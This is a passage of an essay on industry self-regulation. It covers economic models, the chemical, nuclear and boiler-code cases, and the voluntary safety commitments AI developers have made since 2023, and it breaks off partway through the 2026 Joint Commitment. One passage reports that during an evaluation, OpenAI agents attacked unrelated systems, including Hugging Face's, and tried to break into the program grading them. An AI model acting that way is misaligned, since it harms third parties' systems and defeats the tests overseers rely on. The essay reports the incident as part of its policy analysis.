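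| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Makes the voluntary cut |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Makes the voluntary cut |

If the law has a 15 percent chance of passing, the group is easy to satisfy. At 90 percent, the group wants nearly everything, but the industry would almost certainly have to do it all anyway and is willing to pay to avoid that. In between, the industry does better by doing nothing and hoping the law fails.

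However, the group is better off at 50 percent than at 15 percent. It can expect 100 − 20 = 80 from its campaign, compared with about 67 from the voluntary cut under a weak threat. So the amount of voluntary action is a poor measure of how well off the public is.

Lyon and Maxwell find that not knowing how much a campaign would cost its opponents can lead an industry to do more, because it wants to satisfy even a group that can campaign cheaply. They think this might explain why American companies were making voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases while the federal government rejected mandatory ones. Twenty-eight large companies, for example, had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and promised to cut emissions by 4 percent by 2006.

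Lyon had given a different explanation in *Regulation* the year before. He pointed out that the oil, car, aluminum and electricity industries were each divided about climate action, so the companies in them could hardly be acting together to forestall a law. He thought the companies cutting emissions expected to benefit from a law because they could make cuts more cheaply than their competitors. This seems more convincing, at least for companies like Alcoa, which openly supported mandatory climate legislation.

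### Who pays for the package?

An industry that wants to forestall a law also has to get its members to contribute, even though firms that do nothing would escape the law too.

Suppose the industry in the example has ten equal firms, and the package costs 30 in total, however many firms share it. If the law has a 60 percent chance of passing, each firm expects to lose 6 from it. Six firms could pay 5 each for the package and still come out ahead, while the other four would pay nothing and also escape the law. If the law has a 40 percent chance, each firm expects to lose only 4, so at least eight must share the cost to come out ahead.

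Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reach a similar result in a model where the government sets an emissions target for a whole industry and threatens to tax emissions. Free-riding does not stop all voluntary action, because some firms still have a reason to join. Segerson and Miceli also find that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. A firm that pays to cut emissions may lose customers to competitors that do not, which would make it harder to keep firms in the agreement.

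In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, a firm acting alone will cut pollution if its contribution decides whether consumers organize for regulation. This works when a small cut is enough to satisfy consumers, but when a large one is needed, each firm would rather leave the cuts to others, even if consumers then organize. Firms that can act together therefore forestall regulation in more cases than firms that cannot. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust law should let firms agree on pollution cuts, even though it forbids them to agree on prices.

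Maxwell and colleagues do not find that self-regulation necessarily gets harder as the number of firms grows, even though more firms would seem to mean more free-riding. The number of firms also affects how strict a rule consumers could win by lobbying, and so how large a voluntary cut it takes to satisfy them.

### Who checks that firms comply?

Maxwell et al. and Lyon and Maxwell both assume that firms cannot reverse a voluntary cut. That may be true of a new factory, but it is less likely to be true of a promise to behave well, which somebody has to check.

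The US government has long left part of the policing of financial markets to self-regulatory organizations, industry bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange that check on their member stockbrokers. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) conclude that such an organization would investigate its members less often than customers would like if it cared only about the members' welfare.

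Suppose a broker invests a customer's money, which grows to either 100 or 40, and only the broker knows which. If it grows to 100, he can report 40 and keep the other 60. The customer can discourage this by paying him a fee for reporting 100, or the organization can investigate brokers who report 40.

Suppose a broker can make 60 by lying if he isn't caught, and nothing if he is. If the brokers' own regulator investigates half of their reports, he expects to make 30 by lying, so customers have to pay him a fee of about 30 for an honest report. If it investigates only a fifth of the reports, the fee has to be 48. The brokers still compete for customers, but customers wouldn't trust one who charged less. Controlling the investigations therefore gives the brokers some monopoly power.

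The threat of government investigations makes the organization stricter. Suppose that on its own it would investigate 20 percent of bad results, and the government wants 50 percent. The government could investigate the other 30 percent, but its investigations cost more, and brokers would bear part of the cost. The organization therefore does better by investigating the full 50 percent itself. DeMarzo and colleagues write that it does "just enough" to keep the government out.

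This is close to ideal for a government, which gets the investigations it wants without paying for them. But as van Koten (2018) points out in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, it depends on the government being able to see how many investigations the organization carries out. If the government can't see this, an organization that promises 50 percent has a reason to do less once the government believes the promise. A government that realizes this will investigate for itself, and then the organization has no reason to investigate at all.

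In the resulting equilibrium, the government does all the work, at a higher cost. Van Koten also ran laboratory experiments in which people played the two regulators, and the results supported this prediction. He proposes a fairly mild remedy in which the government leaves the investigations to the industry but checks that it carries them out as announced, and punishes it if it does not.

*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) describes another possible drawback of investigations by an industry body. Customers can also discipline an agent through his reputation, without proof of fraud. If an industry body starts to investigate, customers may rely less on reputation, and in the model this can leave agents better off and their customers worse off.

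### What happens after the threat fades?

In the example, the industry pays 30 for the package because it fears a law. Suppose it announces the package when the law has a 40 percent chance of passing, but legislators then lose interest and the chance falls to 10 percent. Keeping the promise still costs 30, but the expected loss from breaking it is now only 10. The industry would do better to break it, unless doing so would revive the threat or the firms have already spent the money.

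Even a small shortfall in the package can leave the public worse off. At 40 percent, the law had an expected value of 80, while the full package is worth 90. If the industry delivers less than about 89 percent of what it promised, the public would have done better to reject the package and wait for the law.

Governments sometimes weaken the threat of legislation themselves. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June after strong opposition, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programs instead. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that industries learn from this. If they expect help with a voluntary program after defeating a bill, they have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to act on their own.

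He describes one policy that works the other way. The administration of George W. Bush promised that companies that cut greenhouse gases early would receive credit if limits later became mandatory. The credits would be worth nothing without a law, so companies that earned them had a reason to want one. They also had a reason to exaggerate, for example by claiming credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

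### What kind of law would it have been?

The example assumes a law that is worth twice what it costs. Suppose instead that the law was badly written, costing 100 and benefiting the public by only 60. With a 60 percent chance of passing, its expected benefit to the public would be 36. The same package that left the public 30 worse off would now leave it 54 better off. This is often the best argument for self-regulation, since the political process can produce rigid rules that cost more than necessary. McChord made a similar complaint about the state coupler laws.

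But a firm's earlier actions may be the reason the law is weak. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) model two firms that sell products of different quality, which can include cleanliness or safety, and a government that plans to set a minimum standard. If the firm with the better product can commit to its quality before the government acts, the government sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. That firm may well prefer the weaker standard, because a strict one would force its competitor to make a more similar product.

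The firm need not look as if it is resisting regulation, because its product is still better than the law requires, and it may win praise for that. Lutz and colleagues warn in particular about long delays between when a legislature orders a new standard and when the standard takes effect.

Moving first can also lead to stricter rules. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, called for a 50 percent cut by 1999 in chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In 1990 the governments changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000.

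Lyon thinks DuPont's promise helped persuade them because it suggested that replacing the chemicals would cost less than they had feared. DuPont also had a large lead in developing the substitutes, so it stood to gain more than any other company from the stricter rule.

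## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

The results have been mixed. American chemical companies that joined their industry's voluntary program probably had fewer accidents, but they did not cut pollution faster than companies that stayed out. Nuclear plants and boilers became safer after industry insiders wrote stricter rules for them. But neither case was purely self-regulation, because a federal agency could shut down a nuclear plant and states turned the boiler rules into law.

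### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent.

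In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most U.S. chemicals, introduced Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the program as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. The association had also worked since its founding to protect its members from harmful government regulation.

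The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over a hundred management practices between them. The codes specified what companies should work on but not what they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

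Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law limited its power to impose other penalties.

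### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemical emissions that factories have to report. Congress created it in 1986, partly because of Bhopal. King and Lenox's data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

They weighted each chemical by how small a spill the government treats as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

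Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, were well known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands.) The heavier polluters probably had the most to gain, since membership made them look much like everyone else.

After 1990 the members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. But when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison could use only companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them, since membership in the data grew only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the program made members worse, but more confident that it did not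 make them better.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed about the same. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators to non-members. They also consider the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully. If so, members would have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were and would have had fewer easy cuts left to make.

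The program's effect is hard to measure, mainly because companies chose whether to join. Some may have joined to get help with stubborn pollution problems, which would make the program look less effective than it was. Others may have been about to clean up anyway and joined for the publicity, which would make it look more effective.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this by looking for factors that affected whether a company joined Responsible Care but not how much a particular plant polluted. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the program too, although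 nothing had changed in Louisiana. If such plants then pollute less than similar plants outside the program, the program probably caused the difference.

A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that those in the self-regulation program polluted 15.9 percent more than equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so membership would have offset nearly four years of those cuts.

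The exact figure is less certain than it looks. The earlier draft used 2,735 plants and found no average difference in pollution per employee, though some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent. The method also assumes that Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana, which is a strong assumption for a chemical company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests cannot rule out every kind of spillover.

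They also had doubts about the data behind the earlier result. King and Lenox had estimated plant size partly from the "production ratio" each plant reported, which was its output divided by the previous year's. In the draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The two studies differ on whether members did worse, but neither found that they did better. The prisoner's dilemma predicts roughly this result when a standard costs each firm money and there is no penalty for breaking it.

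### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction.

A simpler method, which matches members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save $180 million a year. For accidents that involved process safety or a breach of the program's codes, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, which is more than even the larger estimate for accidents overall. Both figures can be right only if other kinds of accident became more common. The direction of the effect seems more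 reliable than its size.

One likely reason the program prevented accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Companies therefore had their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing explosions. Members may also have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because the industry had created the program in response to an accident.

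### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could check on companies and penalize them. The industry later adopted part of this idea. Replying to Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification.

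King later took some credit for the change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report as saying his work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect. But the result is not very surprising if certifiers were checking management systems, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even in a year when its waste goes up.

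### The nuclear industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. All the utilities with nuclear plants joined. They had good reason to, since another serious accident at any plant could have closed the rest. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, refers to this shared risk in its title.

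INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other utilities who can recognize a badly run control room. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. An executive whose plant gets a low grade therefore has to face peers whose own plants could suffer if his is run badly.

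Utilities also have a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. They own a mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would have trouble insuring a very expensive plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, backs up INPO's oversight. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

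The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had privately criticized the plant's management for years, without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The plant was then losing money every day, which seems to have made peer pressure much more effective. INPO took its criticism to the utility's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

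Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns did become much rarer during the 1980s, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The effects of INPO and the new rules are hard to separate because there was no group of nuclear plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the same problem arises in concentrated industries generally when nearly every company joins a self-regulation program at the same time.

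INPO also had an easier job than the chemical association. It dealt with far fewer companies, and these were utilities whose prices the government regulated, so they did not compete much. A utility that spent more on training was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

The government has codified a small part of INPO's work. In 1982 Congress told the commission to set requirements for training plant workers. The commission issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's system for accrediting training programs. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not enough, because Congress had asked for binding requirements. The commission issued a rule in 1993 but still accepted INPO's accreditation as a way to comply.

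### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later Massachusetts set up a board to write rules for building and inspecting boilers. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers now faced the prospect of different rules in every state, much as the railroads had with couplers.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a model boiler code. Its members included boiler makers, boiler insurers and engineering teachers. They borrowed a good deal from the rules in Massachusetts and Ohio, argued with manufacturers for several years, and finished the code in early 1915.

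Unlike the pollution code in Responsible Care, the boiler code gave numbers. Its basic formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could operate was

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, R is the boiler's inside radius and F is a safety factor. For a new boiler, F had to be at least 5, meaning that the boiler should be able to withstand five times its working pressure.

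A boiler might have a radius of 30 inches and be made of half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with joints 80 percent as strong as the plate. The code would allow it a pressure of (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. A manufacturer who wanted 200 pounds would need thicker plate, stronger joints or a narrower boiler. An inspector could check the answer with a ruler and the steel mill's test results.

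The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it. They did so one at a time, and in 1919 their chief inspectors formed a National Board to apply it uniformly. Inspectors employed by a state or an insurance company, not the manufacturer, checked boilers during construction. A boiler that failed could not get the code's official stamp or be legally installed in a state that had adopted the code. Most states eventually adopted it, and the engineers kept revising it as boilers changed.

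The boiler code very likely saved lives, but the usual figures aren't enough to tell how many. Histories of the code often cite more than 1,300 boiler explosions a year around 1910, and explosions later became rare even though steam pressures rose. These totals depend heavily on what the compiler counted as an explosion. Factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors, steelmaking was improving, and insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, all of which could have reduced explosions. Comparing states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late would give much better evidence than a national total.

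Whether this was self-regulation is also debatable. The code came from a professional society whose committee represented many interests, and two states had already passed laws. The engineers mainly contributed one good rule that legislatures could copy instead of each writing their own.

### When do firms keep their promises?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) looked at individual plants instead of whole industries. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which plants that had committed to regulating themselves later complied better with the law.

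Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep theirs, so such commitments may not be a good way to reform bad companies.

The finding on threats complicates the economic models, in which the threat of a law gets firms to act. Short and Toffel think enforcement can strengthen or weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply. On this view, managers feel responsible for a problem they volunteered to fix, but do the minimum if they signed up under threat.

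A simpler explanation may be that plants that sign under threat are less likely to keep their promises. Suppose 40 plants would make the commitment without a threat, and 90 percent of them would keep it. Another 40 sign because of a threat, but only half of them follow through. The share of plants that keep their promise falls from 90 to 70 percent, but the number that do so rises from 36 to 56. Short and Toffel's result concerns how reliable the promises were, so it does not show that threats reduce total improvement.

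Explicit threats and close monitoring also work at different times. A threat can get a company to sign an agreement but may have no further effect. Repeated inspections can then show whether the company is doing what it agreed to do. This fits the case of the railroads, whose couplers still needed inspection years after the law had forced them to buy the equipment.

All the plants in the study were subject to the Clean Air Act throughout, so the results concern promises made in addition to legal requirements. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

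### Do voluntary rules reduce support for laws?

Self-regulation can also affect people outside the industry. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) suspected that companies could use modest voluntary programs to forestall stricter laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports their experiments on voters, activists and government officials, who might otherwise ask for environmental regulation.

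Fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The result for activists and officials is probably the most important. Voters might be expected to lose interest once an industry seems to be dealing with a problem, but activists follow these issues closely and officials would write the rules.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An industry that wants to forestall a law therefore has a reason to recruit its laggards, even if they do little after joining. Responsible Care was probably at some disadvantage, since its members produced most of the country's chemicals but made up only about a tenth of the companies King and Lenox studied.

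Experiments avoid the problem in the research on chemicals, because the researchers decide who hears about a voluntary program. But they measure what people say they want, while a real campaign goes on for years, with opponents pointing out what the program lacks. The experiments also don't show whether the public ends up worse off. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, people stop lobbying because the voluntary offer is better for them than continuing to fight. If they stop because they have overestimated the program, they may end up worse off. The public would have had trouble judging what Responsible Care achieved, since economists needed over a decade of data to find out.

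### Comparing the cases

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Boiler code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | The industry's trade association | An institute founded by the utilities | An engineering society, drawing on two states' rules |
| Did outsiders check? | Not at first; certifiers from 2005 | INPO used staff from rival plants, and federal inspectors checked separately | Yes, state and insurance inspectors |
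| What did a violator lose? | Very little in practice | Reputation among peers, cheaper insurance and possibly permission to operate | The right to install the boiler in states with the code |
| Could government still act? | Yes, under pollution law, but it did not enforce the program's codes | Yes, it could close a plant | Yes, states enforced the code |
| Did government codify the rule? | Not as a pollution standard | Partly, for training | Yes, state by state |

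Insiders or experts wrote the rules in all three cases, so authorship does not explain why the results differed. Outside checking does not explain everything either, because Responsible Care eventually added it and it did not reduce emissions. The clearest difference is how much a violator stood to lose. A boiler maker that ignored ASME's code could lose all its customers in a state, while a chemical company that ignored the pollution code risked embarrassment at a meeting.

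Government kept its powers in every case, but only the nuclear commission and the state boiler inspectors could readily use theirs against a company that failed to meet the standard. The Environmental Protection Agency could fine a chemical company for breaking the law, but not for carrying out Responsible Care poorly.

Codification, the last item in the table, also mostly happened last. It is not necessarily a sign that a voluntary rule was good. The boiler code was probably easy to codify because it was precise enough for an inspector to apply, and that precision would also have made it useful without a law. Responsible Care's pollution code contained very little that a legislature could copy.

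### Why these cases?

Three cases cannot support a general rule, and these three are not typical. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Brockton each killed people or frightened them badly. An industry whose harms are slow or hard to trace may never face that kind of pressure, and may never produce a code to study.

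Successful programs are also more likely to become famous. ASME and INPO still exist and have good reason to tell their own histories, while a voluntary code that its members dropped after two years leaves few records. King's advice on effective programs, which includes outside coercion and third-party checks, may be sound, but a list based on well-known programs can miss failed ones that had the same features.

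The quality of the evidence also depends on government. King and Lenox could check on Responsible Care because a federal law, not the program itself, required chemical plants to publish their emissions. They note that the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

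## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Since 2023, AI developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish what they find. Some also promised to stop if a model became too dangerous. They have mostly kept the easy promises, such as publishing a safety framework, but have done worse on those that were demanding or hard for outsiders to check. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Six companies made the newest promises at the White House that September, and the first of these fall due at the end of the year.

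### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for weaknesses, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish a report on each significant new model.

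The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) described the promises as a stopgap that the companies intended to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording suggests that the companies weren't trying to forestall regulation, although a company that hoped to avoid it could have agreed to the same sentence without giving anything up.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to a news report carried by Nordot. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. More companies signed later, but METR counted only twelve with published frameworks in 2025, so several signatories had not published one.

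In July 2023, OpenAI made a more exact promise of its own, to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. Even though the promise included a number, outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about the team's requests for computing power talked to a reporter.

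### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

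A zero means the company had published nothing that earned a point. It may still have guarded its model weights well, since they are among its most valuable property, and it has good reason not to describe its defenses publicly. The scores are better evidence of whether companies kept promises to publish something, because a company that publishes nothing has broken those promises.

Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. The delay was short, but the public was already using the model, and Google had decided for itself what counted as a release.

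*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. It assessed the documents, not the companies' conduct. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no capability at which the company would pause development.

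A company can score 8 percent on this test without breaking a promise, because the criteria reflect the researchers' idea of a good framework. It could also score well and then ignore its framework. The low scores mainly show that the companies had promised little that anyone could hold them to. Responsible Care's pollution code had the same problem.

The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. These grades are more subjective than Wang's scores, and they mix a company's promises with its other behavior.

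### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised that if its safety measures fell behind its models, it would pause the training of more powerful ones.

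| Promise in 2023 | What Anthropic did later |
|---|---|
| Apply stronger safeguards to a more dangerous model | Applied them in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
| Test models at set intervals | Finished one round three days late, then lengthened the interval from three months to six |
| Define the fourth safety level before training a model that reached the third | Dropped the promise in 2024 |
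| Pause training if safeguards fell behind | Made the pause conditional in February 2026 |

The late tests hardly matter, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is more important. Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the policy did affect what the company did. But Anthropic kept its promise partly by weakening it first. About a week before the release, it changed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handled the weights.

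In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this version, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It turned some safeguards it had required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals and outside review of some of the reports.

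The company said its tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to convince anyone else that a model had crossed a line. It also said that governments had lost interest in regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

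Kaplan is describing a prisoner's dilemma, and his argument is fair if a pause would simply give the lead to a less careful company. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. By 2026 it had a large business to lose, which probably made pausing look much more expensive.

Some earlier policies also made safeguards depend on what rivals did. From 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own model would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025, but said it would first make the change public and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

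By September 2026, the leaders of the largest developers were saying publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, according to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its safety practices and report incidents. But limits on the pace of AI would need agreement among companies and help from government.

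In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the evaluators had started work. Anthropic is now committing on its own to the measures it can carry out alone, and asking others to join it in the rest. This is weaker than the pause it promised in 2023, but outside evaluators working inside the company are much more likely to notice a broken promise.

### Early access for the government

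The Trump administration also asked developers for voluntary promises. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made such agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

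On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a wider voluntary scheme. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes the central clause, under which developers can "provide the Federal Government with access to covered frontier models" thirty days before releasing them. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a release.

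An earlier draft had a window of ninety days. Trump canceled its signing event in May, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says the delay followed industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

The Next Web calls the ninety-day testing mandatory, but Fortune describes that version as voluntary too. If Fortune is right, and McDonogh is right about the pushback, people in the industry objected to a longer review that any company could have refused. That would suggest developers will accept little inconvenience voluntarily. But McDonogh is only one source, and he does not work for a frontier developer.

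The scheme may also have been less voluntary than it looked. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as an implicit threat to every developer and argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". After that, developers had reason to stay on good terms with the White House. But the threat depended on the administration's displeasure rather than a published rule, so developers could not know what would satisfy the administration.

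### The testing framework that nobody published

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for testing the models. They finished on time, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

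According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests measure how well a model can hack. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified but still unpublished, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. But Semafor was told on the day of the White House briefing that all three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor noted that a company outside the briefing might struggle to decide whether to join a scheme it could not read.

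Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, but secret rules are harder to justify. Without seeing the rules, the public cannot tell whether a model passed, or what the developer was supposed to do if it failed. A factory owner in 1915 could look up the boiler code and work out the pressure limit himself.

A government review thirty days before public release could also easily come too late, because accidents can happen while a model is still being evaluated. During an evaluation that summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

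### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

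1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
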